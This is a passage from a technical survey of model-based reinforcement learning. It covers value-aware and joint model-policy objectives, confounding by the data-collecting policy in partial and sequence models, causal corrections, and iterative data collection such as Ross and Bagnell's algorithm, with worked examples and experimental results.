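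They also ran 1,000 small, randomly generated decision processes per setting, with models too simple to represent the transitions. The corrected loss gave the most accurate values whenever the environment was stochastic, ahead of a model fitted by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the best evidence that value-aware fitting works as intended under misspecification. However, the experiment only estimated the value of one fixed policy, so it did not test whether a planner would exploit the model's errors.

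On the humanoid tasks in the robot experiments, the value-aware loss achieved little unless the model also learned to predict the next compressed state. The successful agents therefore combine a value loss with a prediction loss, which gives the model something to learn while the value estimates are still poor. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) suggests combining value and prediction differently, by weighting each prediction error in proportion to how steeply the value changes nearby. It also notes that most work on decision-aware models assumes deterministic transitions and a single best estimate of the model, which leaves random environments comparatively untested.

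### Fitting the model and the policy together

Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the policy on one objective, so that neither step works against the other. Let $p(\tau)$ and $q(\tau)$ be the probabilities of a run $\tau$ in the environment and in the model under the same policy, and let $R(\tau)$ be its return, which must be positive. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

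$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p}[R(\tau)] = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}R(\tau)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log R(\tau) + \log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right].$$

The right-hand side scores runs in the model by their return, minus a penalty for transitions that are unlikely in reality. Raising this score, by changing either the model or the policy, raises a guaranteed minimum for the real return.

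This objective solves the $u^2$ example. If the environment and the models all have a little noise of the same size, the ratio is finite and the penalty is proportional to $(\theta u-u^2)^2$, which is zero only if the model is right about the chosen action. To get the best score, the model must predict landing on 1 and incur no penalty, which happens only when $\theta=1$ and $u=1$. The model is still wrong about nearly every other action, but the plan doesn't use those actions.

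In practice the agent doesn't know $p$, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones. The classifier needs real transitions near the planned action. If all the data are near $u=0.5$, its estimate of the ratio at $u=1$ is a guess, and the guarantee no longer holds.

One experiment tested the idea on a grid with obstacles, using a model so coarse that it had to make the same predictions across each three-by-three block of cells. Near a wall, this model averages blocked and open cells and predicts that the agent might pass through. Without the penalty, the agent tried to walk through the wall, but with it, the agent avoided these blocks and reached the goal.

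When transitions are random, the fitted model is inaccurate by design. The best $q(\tau)$ is proportional to $p(\tau)R(\tau)$, so it overweights high-return outcomes. If two runs are equally likely and return 1 and 3, the model gives them probabilities of ¼ and ¾ and predicts an average return of 2.5 instead of 2. The penalty corrects for this in the score, but using the model with the ordinary reward would overestimate the return.

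On larger robot tasks, the penalty discouraged exploration and lowered performance, so Eysenbach and colleagues removed it from the policy's reward and kept only the new way of training the model. This version was about as good as MBPO on three locomotion tasks and better on four manipulation tasks. Without the penalty, the score is no longer a lower bound on the real return, so these results don't test that guarantee.

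Vemula and colleagues keep separate steps for the model and the policy but derive both from one equation for the loss. The usual split of the loss involves the model's value for the best policy $\pi^*$, which the agent doesn't know. They rewrite it using only $\hat V$, the value of the planned policy $\hat\pi$ in the model. For rewards instead of costs, the result is

$$\begin{aligned}
(1-\gamma)\big[J(\pi^*,P)-J(\hat\pi,P)\big] ={}& \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[\hat Q(s,a)-\hat V(s)\big] \\
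&+ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[(P-\hat P)\hat V\big] \\
&+ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\hat\pi}}\big[(\hat P-P)\hat V\big],
\end{aligned}$$

where $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the model's value for taking $a$ once and then following $\hat\pi$. The first line is how much the model thinks the agent would gain by copying the actions of $\pi^*$ one at a time. It is zero or negative if $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the model, but the agent doesn't have to plan that thoroughly. It is enough that no single change of action looks much better in the states that $\pi^*$ visits. This is the laziness of the title, and it can save a great deal of computation, since full planning may take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the horizon.

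The other two lines contain errors in expected next-state value, as in the value-aware losses, but only for $\hat V$, which the agent can compute. The model is therefore trained to predict next states whose value under $\hat V$ is correct. Because $\hat V$ changes with every new model and plan, Vemula and colleagues fit the model repeatedly with methods designed for changing targets.

The averages in this equation are over the occupancies of $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, whatever the training loss. Vemula and colleagues assume that the agent can sample from an exploration distribution close to a good policy's occupancy, for instance from expert demonstrations. They have no substitute for the occupancy of $\hat\pi$, so their agent runs each new plan in the real environment to collect the missing data.

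## When the model leaves out what the collecting policy saw

If $\pi_b$, the policy that collected the data, acted on information that the model does not receive, then $\pi_b$ affects the frequencies that the agent fits its model to. Collecting more data or using a richer model class does not fix this, though they can correct errors from too little data or a misspecified model class.

### Hugging bears

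*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) illustrates this with a small decision process called FuzzyBear. An agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 0.5. It then hugs the bear or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging a teddy, −0.5 for hugging a grizzly and 0 for running away. An agent that hugs without looking gets an average reward of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.5) = 0.25$.

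Suppose the agent's model predicts the reward from the two actions alone, without the bear. This is a partial model, meaning one that neither receives nor generates everything the agent observes. Such models, like the one MuZero uses, are popular when observations are images, because generating every image along a rollout is slow.

The policy that collected the data did see the bear, and it mostly hugged teddies. If 90% of the recorded hugs were of teddies, the average reward for a recorded hug is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.85$, so the model predicts 0.85 for going to the forest and hugging.

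Suppose the agent can also stay at home for a guaranteed reward of 0.6. Staying home is the best choice, since even an agent that looks at the bear and always responds correctly earns only 0.5 in the forest. But if a share $q$ of recorded hugs were of teddies, the model predicts a reward of $1.5q - 0.5$ for hugging. When $q$ is above about 73%, this exceeds 0.6 and the agent plans to visit the forest.

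| How often $\pi_b$ responds correctly to the bear | Teddy share of recorded hugs | Predicted reward for hugging | Plan | Actual return of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | stay home | 0.6 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.55 | stay home | 0.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.85 | visit and hug | 0.25 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | visit and hug | 0.25 |

The model overestimates the value of hugging more when the collecting policy is better. Rezende and colleagues checked the 90% case by training a policy only on rollouts from a partial model. Over 50 runs, the policy earned less than 0.6 on average while the model predicted more than 0.6.

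### Observing an action and setting it

The model has learned the distribution of rewards among runs in which $\pi_b$ happened to choose these actions. With $s_1$ for the bear, $a_0$ for visiting the forest and $a_1$ for hugging, this observational prediction is

$$p(r \mid s_0,a_0,a_1) = \sum_{s_1} \frac{P(s_1 \mid s_0,a_0)\,\pi_b(a_1 \mid s_1)}{\sum_{s_1'} P(s_1' \mid s_0,a_0)\,\pi_b(a_1 \mid s_1')}\; p(r \mid s_1,a_1).$$

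The fraction is the share of recorded hugs that went to bear $s_1$, and it contains $\pi_b$. A planner needs the interventional prediction instead, which gives the reward when the agent hugs whatever bear it meets:

$$p(r \mid s_0,\mathrm{do}(a_0),\mathrm{do}(a_1)) = \sum_{s_1} P(s_1 \mid s_0,a_0)\, p(r \mid s_1,a_1).$$

The do-operator, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, marks an action that someone sets regardless of the circumstances that used to influence it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a farmer who wants to know how a sprinkler affects the slipperiness of a pavement. The season influences both the rain and the use of the sprinkler, so the average slipperiness on days when the sprinkler ran partly reflects the season. Switching the sprinkler on regardless of the season removes the link between the season and the sprinkler.

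We calculate the effect of an intervention by writing the joint probability as a product with one factor for each variable given its causes, then deleting the factor for the variable that is set. In the forest, the product is $P(s_1 \mid s_0,a_0)\,\pi_b(a_1 \mid s_1)\,p(r \mid s_1,a_1)$. Deleting the middle factor leaves the interventional formula, which does not depend on $\pi_b$.

The bear is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome. The two predictions agree if $\pi_b$ ignores the bear, because $\pi_b(a_1 \mid s_1)$ then cancels from the fraction. They also agree in a deterministic environment, where the first action determines which bear appears.

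### Why a longer log does not help

The observational formula doesn't depend on sample size, so ten times as many records would reduce the sampling error but leave the model's prediction at 0.85. A larger network would fit the same number. The prediction also matches held-out records, in which the average reward of hugs is 0.85.

The log also covers every state-action pair well, because a policy that responds correctly 90% of the time still hugs and flees both kinds of bear. An agent that added the bear to its model could use the same log to predict all the rewards correctly.

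Sometimes nobody recorded the missing information, and then the log may be unable to settle which plan is best. Suppose a worn machine is hot on half of all mornings and cool on the rest, at random. A service works 90% of the time on a cool machine and 10% of the time on a hot one, which averages to the familiar 0.5. A foreman feels the machine and services it on 90% of hot mornings but only 10% of cool ones. The log lists the services and their results but not the heat. The success rate in it is

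$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18.$$

This is below 0.207, the threshold at which servicing becomes worthwhile, so the plan is never to service. The loss is 13.9, the same as with the earlier estimate of 0.2.

The same log could come from a workshop where heat makes no difference, services work 18% of the time, and the foreman decides by coin toss. In that workshop, the best policy is never to service. Even an infinitely long log would have the same statistics in both workshops, so no method of analysis can distinguish them without further assumptions. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that environments producing identical logs can respond differently to an intervention.

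Logs of human decisions often omit information that influenced those decisions. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, give the example of medical records that list treatments and outcomes but not the symptoms or intuition behind a doctor's choice. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, the drug can look harmful in the records even though it helps. Robot logs can have the same problem. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) describes data collected in controlled settings by agents with better sensors than the later learner has, so the recorded choices reflect readings that the learner does not have.

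### Merged states

A model that treats several real states as one has a similar problem. Let $z$ be a merged state that contains several real states $s$. As the log grows, the estimated probability of moving from $z$ to another merged state $z'$ approaches

$$\hat P(z' \mid z,a) = \sum_{s \in z} \mu(s \mid z,a)\, P(z' \mid s,a),$$

where $\mu(s \mid z,a)$ is the share of records of the pair $(z,a)$ in which the real state was $s$. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) defines merged transitions by a weighted sum of this kind and allows any weights that add up to 1. When an agent estimates the model from a log, $\pi_b$ determines the weights. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) accordingly writes the merged transition model with the policy as an index.

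The foreman's choices affected the weights because he could feel the heat. But a policy can also affect them without using any information the model lacks, because its earlier actions influence which real states occur. Suppose the log records only "worn", but a machine is lightly worn at first and badly worn after running another day. A service works 90% of the time on a lightly worn machine and 10% of the time on a badly worn one, and a failed service changes nothing. Without looking at the degree of wear, an owner who always services at once records a success rate of 0.9, while one who always waits a day records 0.1. The plan computed from the second log is never to service, which is worth 61.4, although servicing at once is worth 83.5.

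*An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) points out that samples an agent collects by acting in merged states can depend on one another. When they do, guarantees that treat each recorded next state as an independent draw don't apply directly.

*Bad Habits* (2023) calls the general phenomenon policy confounding, in which the agent's own behaviour creates a correlation that holds only while the behaviour continues. In a deterministic game, for instance, an agent with a fixed policy is always at the same place at the same time, so it can learn to choose actions by the time instead of by its position. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes such habits as shortcuts that fail once the agent leaves its usual trajectories, even though the environment hasn't changed. Following a planned policy usually takes the agent off those trajectories.

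### Sequence models that learn from their own actions

A sequence model is a network trained to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do with text. If the training sequences contain an expert's actions and observations, the model can also act, by sampling from its prediction of the expert's next action. It does this without a separate planning step, but the difference between observing an action and setting it still matters.

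Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every box opened in the expert's data contains the prize. A model trained on these data, without being told where the prize is, picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. The model wrongly treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, because the expert's choice was such evidence in the data. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

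In a longer task the error builds up. Ortega and colleagues modelled an expert who faces five slot machines. The best one pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and picks it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that imitates this expert without being told which machine is best should infer it from the payouts. If the model also treats its own choices as if the expert had made them, choosing machine 3 multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, against any other machine, by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. If machine 3 then fails to pay, that should divide those odds by 3. Together the two updates double the odds, so the model assigns machine 3 a higher probability of being the best even after it fails to pay.

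They show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the model conditioned on its own actions, it settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. When it treated its actions as interventions and learned only from the payouts, it ended up mostly on the best machine in all three. These runs illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs. The same thing can happen in a dialogue, where a language model treats its own earlier mistake about a menu as evidence of what is on the menu.

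Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that needs an expert present during training. The model acts, and the expert states what the right action would have been. Training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability, while the sequence continues from the action the model took. A fixed set of demonstrations cannot supply these corrections, because nobody knows what the expert would have done after the model's action. Ortega and colleagues stress that this holds even if the data contain every possible sequence. The effect is negligible when the observations themselves make the hidden information clear.

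Other sequence models credit luck to the agent's actions. A Decision Transformer learns to predict actions from the state and the return that followed. To use it, one asks for a high return, and it outputs the actions that usually preceded such a return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails in a gambling task with three actions, which the collecting policy chose equally often. The safe action always earns 1. One gamble earns 1 half of the time but averages −2.5, and the other gamble never earns exactly 1. Of the runs that earned 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third the gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions and earns

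$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

The result depends on the collecting policy $\pi_b$. If $\pi_b had chosen that gamble four times as often as the safe action, the model would choose it two-thirds of the time and earn −1.33.

Asking for a return of 1 selects the runs in which the gamble succeeded, so the selected data misrepresent the environment. Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably achieve a goal that occurs in its data only if selecting runs by that goal leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Their method, ESPER, therefore groups runs using features that don't help predict the environment's random outcomes. It labels each run with the average return of its group, and the model learns to choose actions given that average.

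The best possible score on each task is 1. ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task, 0.99 on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. The Decision Transformer scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57 on the same tasks. A conventional method that estimates the value of each action also scored 1.0 on the gambling task, because it averages over all the results of an action, including the losses. These results come from three seeds per task.

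### Modelling the history

If $\pi_b$ acted only on the recorded history $h$, a model that conditions on all of $h$ avoids the problem. For any hidden variable $u$,

$$\Pr(u \mid h,a) = \frac{\Pr(u \mid h)\,\pi_b(a \mid h)}{\sum_{u'}\Pr(u' \mid h)\,\pi_b(a \mid h)} = \Pr(u \mid h).$$

The policy cancels, so the action adds no information about $u$ beyond what the history provides. In the example of the lightly and badly worn machines, the history includes how long the machine has been worn and whether it ran on those days, which is enough to distinguish the two conditions. In FuzzyBear, the model has to generate the bear and use it as an input when predicting the reward.

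This is slow with images, and irrelevant details make the simulated returns noisier. Long histories also divide the log into many cases with few records each, which worsens coverage. The method fails when $\pi_b$ used information missing from the log, such as the heat the foreman felt.

### Recording the intended action

Rezende and colleagues propose a cheaper model for agents that collect their own data. It conditions on a variable $z$ through which everything $\pi_b$ knew had to pass on its way to the action. One such variable is the action the agent intended before random exploration occasionally replaced it. Given the intention, the executed action carries no further information about the bear. The effect of setting the action is then

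$$p(r \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(r \mid z,a).$$

This is called backdoor adjustment. Suppose the agent's intentions in the forest are correct 90% of the time. When it intends to hug, the bear is a teddy with probability 0.9, and the average reward for hugging is 0.85. When it intends to run, the bear is a teddy with probability 0.1, and the average reward for an exploratory hug is $0.1 - 0.45 = -0.35$. Each intention occurs half the time, so the average reward for hugging regardless of intention is $0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times (-0.35) = 0.25$, which is correct. Hugging only when the agent intends to hug gives an average reward of 0.425. Both are below 0.6, so the plan is to stay home.

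The agent must sometimes take each action under each intention, because otherwise it never observes the −0.35. Rezende and colleagues saw this in a 3D maze with food placed at random on the left or right. Their corrected model generated food in about half of its rollouts, which is the correct rate, while the ordinary partial model generated it too often. When the policy became nearly deterministic later in training, the corrected model also began to generate food too often. They recommend keeping some exploration permanently.

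The model also supports only plans that use the starting state, the actions and $z$. An intention to hug gives only partial information about the bear, so to evaluate a policy that uses other features, the agent has to collect data with that policy and refit the model. The method can be used on a doctor's records only if someone wrote down what the doctor intended to do and chance sometimes overrode that intention.

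In a small version of Pac-Man, tree search earned visibly more reward with the corrected model than with the ordinary one. But MuZero's search did surprisingly well on random environments even with an uncorrected model. Rezende and colleagues explain that the value predicted after the first action is still correct, because the model is conditioned on the state in which the agent chooses that action. The bias begins with the second action, so it affects a shallow search less.

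### Randomising the actions

Actions chosen purely at random carry no information about the bear, but partial randomisation removes only part of the bias. If random actions replace a share $\sigma$ of the actions that a 90% correct policy takes in the forest, the teddy share of hugs is $0.9 - 0.4\sigma$ and the predicted reward for hugging is $0.85 - 0.6\sigma$. More than 42% of the actions have to be random before the plan is right. Marking the random actions in the log and fitting the model to those alone is much more efficient, because the predicted reward for hugging is then 0.25 for any $\sigma$ above zero.

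Randomising the collecting policy does not fix the problem when the model merges states whose mixture depends on earlier actions. If the owner of the lightly or badly worn machine tosses a coin each day to decide whether to service it, only one service in eleven happens while the machine is lightly worn. The recorded success rate is about 0.17, and the resulting plan is never to service the machine.

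Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, tested randomised data collection for learned world models in three simulated tasks. Agents had to open two doors in order, reach goals without colliding, or pass each other in a narrow corridor. Each agent took a random action instead of its expert action with probability $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ grew, the models' error under an adversarial policy fell steadily, by up to a factor of about 100 in the collision task.

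The reason the error fell is less clear. Ghosh assumes that an agent's hidden intention affects the next state only through the agents' actions, so a model that receives the full state and all the actions has everything relevant to the next state. Random actions also improve coverage, which could explain the lower error by itself. Across 1,240 models, Ghosh found that the randomness mattered more than the causal graph built into a model. At equal $\sigma$, a model without a graph did as well as one with it, except when parts of the state were hidden or the layout changed.

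The benefit did not extend to rearranged layouts, where the error was 1.9 times that on the training layout at $\sigma=0.01$ and 5.3 times at $\sigma=0.99$. Random actions can also destroy the cooperation that the model is supposed to learn, most visibly in the corridor. They may be dangerous outside a simulator, where Ghosh advises against uniform randomisation without a separate safety layer.

### When the log is all there is

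When the log is fixed and leaves out information the policy used, the agent needs assumptions. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use proxies, which are recorded quantities that depend on the hidden variable. If the proxies vary enough with that variable for certain matrices to be invertible, the agent can reconstruct the average reward that a policy without access to the variable would earn. This corrects the rewards but not the transition model, which is still an average shaped by the expert's choices. In the foreman's log, the rewards are known and the transition probability is wrong, so the correction would leave the estimate at 0.18.

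Without proxies, the agent can still compute which transition probabilities are compatible with the log. The foreman serviced the machine on half of all worn days, with a success rate of 0.18. On the other half, the success rate of a service could have been anything from 0 to 1. The success rate over all worn days is therefore between $0.5 \times 0.18 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.09$ and $0.5 \times 0.18 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.59$. This range contains the true rate of 0.5.

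*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* plans on the worst model in such a range, which guarantees a minimum probability of reaching a goal. For the owner, the worst case is 0.09, and planning on it means never servicing. The owner can trust that plan's predicted value but still loses 13.9. Because the threshold of 0.207 lies inside the range, the owner can't tell from the log whether to service. Servicing on a few dozen randomly chosen mornings would probably provide enough data to decide.

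## Collecting new data with the planned policy

An agent that can still act can run the planned policy in the environment, add the new records to the log, refit the model and plan again. If the model overstates the value of an action and the plan therefore includes it, the agent takes that action and the new records show the error. In the example of the 21 routes, the agent often chose a 50% route that had succeeded in all four tries. If it keeps taking that route, about half of the new trips fail, and the route's estimated success rate usually drops below the good route's 0.8 within five trips.

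Control engineers have long collected new data with the planned policy. Ross and Bagnell cite Atkeson and Schaal (1997) and Abbeel and Ng (2005), who started from an expert's demonstrations, then repeatedly ran the best policy for the current model and refitted the model to all the data so far. Abbeel and Ng proved that this loop finds a policy as good as the expert's if the model class contains the true system. The problem is harder when the class is misspecified.

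### Why the old records have to stay

The newest records are the most relevant to the current plan, but refitting the model on them alone can keep the agent from ever settling on a plan. In the earlier $u^2$ system, the models are $s'=\theta u$ and the goal is to land on state 1. Data near $u=0.5$ led to a plan of $u=2$, and data near $u=2$ give $\theta=2$ and a plan of $u=0.5$, so an agent that refits on only the latest batch alternates between these two actions forever.

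If the agent pools all its batches, the plans after the first log are 2, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.57. The tenth plan is 0.73. The twentieth is 0.90 and lands on 0.81. The pooled estimate $\theta$ is an average of all the actions tried so far, each weighted by $u^2$. As long as the planned action is below 1, $\theta$ is above 1, so each new batch lowers $\theta$ and raises the next plan. The plan rises slowly because the single batch at $u=2$ has sixteen times the weight of a batch at $u=0.5$.

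Wang and colleagues' experiments, in which favouring recent records helped, don't contradict this, because their weighting kept the older records in the fit and their policies changed gradually between refits.

### Half from the plan, half from exploration

Ross and Bagnell turned the engineers' loop into an algorithm with a guarantee that holds even when the model class is misspecified. They adapted the algorithm from DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), an earlier method for imitating an expert.

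1. Start with any model and plan on it.
2. Collect a batch of transitions. For each one, toss a coin. On heads, draw a state-action pair from a fixed exploration distribution $\nu$ and record the next state. On tails, run the current planned policy from the start, stop with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, and record the last transition.
3. Add the batch to all earlier data and update the model with a no-regret learner.
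4. Plan on the new model and return to step 2.

The exploration distribution can come from an expert's runs, from an existing policy with some random actions mixed in, or from points near a trajectory the designer wants the system to follow. The stopping rule in step 2 ends a run at time $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, which is the weight on time $t$ in the occupancy, so the recorded pair is a draw from the planned policy's occupancy.

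A no-regret learner chooses a model before each new batch arrives, and over many batches its average loss approaches or falls below that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Refitting on the latest batch alone is not no-regret in the $u^2$ system. The model with $\theta=0.5$ predicts a landing on 1 for $u=2$, with a squared error of 9. The model with $\theta=2$ makes the same prediction for $u=0.5$, with a squared error of 0.56. The average over each cycle is 4.8, while a constant $\theta$ of 1.91 would average 0.26.

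Refitting the model on the pooled data, with a small penalty on large parameters, is a no-regret learning method if the loss is convex, as squared error is for a linear model. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't directly cover neural network world models trained in the same loop.

### Which coefficient disappears

The one-shot bound contains the average of two coverage coefficients, $c_{\hat\pi}$ for the planned policy and $c_{\pi'}$ for the comparison policy. Collecting data with the planned policies removes $c_{\hat\pi}$.

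In the iterative algorithm, batch $n$ has the distribution $\rho_n = \tfrac12\nu + \tfrac12 d^{\pi_n}$, where $\pi_n$ is the current planned policy. Let $e_n(s,a)$ be the current model's error on a pair, and let $c_{\pi'}$ be the largest ratio of $d^{\pi'}$ to $\nu$. By the same steps as before, the loss of $\pi_n$ depends on the average of $e_n$ under two occupancies:

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_n}}[e_n] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}[e_n]\big) \le \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_n}}[e_n] + c_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[e_n]\big) \le c_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_n}[e_n].$$

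The second inequality holds because $c_{\pi'}$ is at least 1. The planned policy needs no coefficient, since half of the batch comes from its own occupancy. Averaging over $N$ rounds gives the theorem, written here for rewards:

$$J(\pi',P) - J(\bar\pi,P) \le \bar\epsilon_{\text{plan}} + c_{\pi'}\cdot\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\big(\bar\epsilon_{\text{class}} + \bar\epsilon_{\text{regret}}\big).$$

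Here $\bar\pi$ is a mixture that draws one of the $N$ policies at the start of each run and follows it throughout. The best of the $N$ policies does at least as well as the mixture. The planning error $\bar\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is an average over the rounds, and $\bar\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the lowest error any single model in the class achieves on the pooled distribution. The term $\bar\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ shrinks to zero as the rounds continue.

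In the earlier case where the planned policy's coefficient is at least 50, a $c_{\pi'}$ of 2 gives a multiplier of at least 26 in the one-shot bound and 2 in the iterative bound. But the two bounds also multiply different errors, because the pooled data come from more distributions than $\nu$ alone and one model has to fit all of them.

Ross and Bagnell also work out how much data the algorithm needs when the model class contains the true model. For a tabular model, the number of transitions grows with $|S|^2|A|/\big(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4\big)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the desired accuracy before multiplying by $c_{\pi'}$. They compare this with a bound for R-max, a method that seeks out poorly known state-action pairs, which grows with $|S|^2|A|/\big(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6\big)$. The comparison somewhat favors the iterative algorithm, because R-max has to find the important pairs itself,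 whereas the iterative algorithm is given $\nu$. For simpler model classes, the amount of data needed can depend only on the complexity of the class and not on the number of states.

### When the plan can still be poor

If the planning is accurate, the theorem implies that either the loop finds policies that compete with every policy that $\nu$ covers well, or no single model in the class fits the pooled data with low error. In the second case, the policy may still be poor, and more rounds won't help because the agent needs a better model class.

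The pooled data can at least reveal this problem. In the $u^2$ system, it can't be detected from the first log alone, but once the log also contains actions near 2, no value of $\theta$ fits all the records. The problem is harder to detect in a random environment, because even the true model can't predict individual outcomes.

The choice of $\nu$ also affects the plan. Suppose half of every batch in the $u^2$ system comes from exploration. If the exploratory actions are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the planned action settles at 0.78 and the system reaches 0.62. This is better than the 0.44 from the one-shot fit to the same spread, but the exploration data still pull the model away from the right answer. If the exploratory actions are near 1, the planned action settles at 1. The ideal $\nu$ is therefore the occupancy of a near-optimal policy, which is hard to get without an expert.

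In this system the agent would do better without the evenly spread exploration, since pooling its own data leads to the right action. In other systems, the data collected by following the plan never correct the model, so the loop needs exploration to succeed. Ross and Bagnell insist on an even split between the two kinds of data because, if the share of exploration data is small, a model that ignores it may have the lowest total error.

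The theorem also applies only to the best policy in the sequence and to the mixture. Picking the best policy requires testing the candidates in the real environment. The last policy, which most people would use, has a guarantee only if the occupancies converge over the rounds, and they may not. In the experiments, the last policy often did as well as the others.

### Learning to fly a simulated helicopter

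Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, which has a 21-dimensional state and four controls. The two tasks were hovering in place and flying a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles an axis four times at a fixed distance and speed with its nose pointing at the axis. Random forces disturbed the helicopter in both tasks.

The models were linear, and those for the funnel had separate parameters for each time step. One version of the hover task delayed the controls by a step, which no model based on the current state alone can represent. For hovering, each method collected 100 transitions a round, over 50 rounds without the delay and 100 with it. For the funnel, each method collected 500 transitions a round over 100 rounds. Every experiment ran with 20 random seeds.

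The three exploration distributions were points scattered around the desired trajectory, runs of an expert controller, and runs of the same expert with noise added to its controls. The one-shot method collected all its data from one of these. Abbeel and Ng's method used the expert in the first round only, then collected data with its own policies.

On both tasks, the iterative algorithm beat one-shot fitting with every exploration distribution, and given enough rounds it always learned to fly well. In each version of the hover task, the one-shot method did well with only one of the three distributions, so its success depended on a choice the designer must make in advance. Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then stalled. Ross and Bagnell attribute the stall to the lack of expert data after the first round, the main difference between the two iterative methods.

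The iterative algorithm outperformed the expert at hovering. The expert controller used a linear approximation of the true dynamics around the hover state. Noise and delay often pushed the helicopter away from that state, and a linear model fitted to the states it actually visited was more useful there. The theorem does not require this improvement over the expert. The expert was computed from the simulator's own equations, and a real project would need a human pilot or an existing controller in its place.

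### Fine-tuning world models on the planner's trajectories

Current world models have the same mismatch between the data and the plan. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of reducing it. The experiments start from DINO-WM, a world model that predicts compressed representations of images, and plan by gradient descent. The planner begins with random actions, computes how a small change in each would affect the distance between the predicted end state and the goal, adjusts the actions to reduce that distance, and repeats.

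Their first method, online world modelling, is a version of the loop above. It takes the start and end of a recorded trajectory, plans a route between them, executes the planned actions in a simulator to find out where they really lead, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The new trajectories accumulate, but the published procedure doesn't mix the original data into the fine-tuning, which Ross and Bagnell's split would require.

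The second method, adversarial world modelling, collects no new data. It shifts each recorded state and action slightly, in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, and trains the model to predict the original next state. These training examples are not exactly correct, since a slightly different action usually has a slightly different result. But they make the model's predictions change more smoothly with the actions, so gradient descent is less likely to get stuck.

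The three main tasks are pushing a T-shaped block into position (PushT), steering a ball through a maze (PointMaze) and passing through a door into another room (Wall). The table gives success rates in percent over 50 trials, with replanning during each trial. The last column shows results for the original model with the cross-entropy method, a slower search that samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them.

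| Task | Original model | Online fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | Original model, sampling search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |

Online fine-tuning helped on one task out of three. If the agent planned only once, success on PointMaze fell from 24% to 14% and changed little on the other tasks. Adversarial fine-tuning helped on all three, and the agent then matched or beat the sampling search in about a tenth of the time. Adversarial fine-tuning also raised success from 42% to 76% on Reacher, a two-jointed arm task. Success rates varied by roughly 3 to 12 points between batches of trials, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

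On PushT, the model was less accurate on the planner's trajectories than on the expert's before fine-tuning. Online fine-tuning removed that disadvantage, but gradient-based planning succeeded no more often, so the distribution shift can't have been the main obstacle there. A plausible obstacle is a rough landscape for gradient descent, since the success rate in a single run of the sampling search, which needs no gradients, rose from 78% to 90% with the same fine-tuned model. On PointMaze, however, that search's success rate fell from 90% to 62%, so roughness doesn't explain both results.

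### Alternating between world model and robot policy

In robotics, the planned policy is often a large network that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. Several projects from 2026 alternate between improving this policy and improving a world model that generates video of what the robot's actions would cause. In each round, they run the policy on the robot, update the world model with the new recordings, and then train the policy on rollouts generated by the world model.

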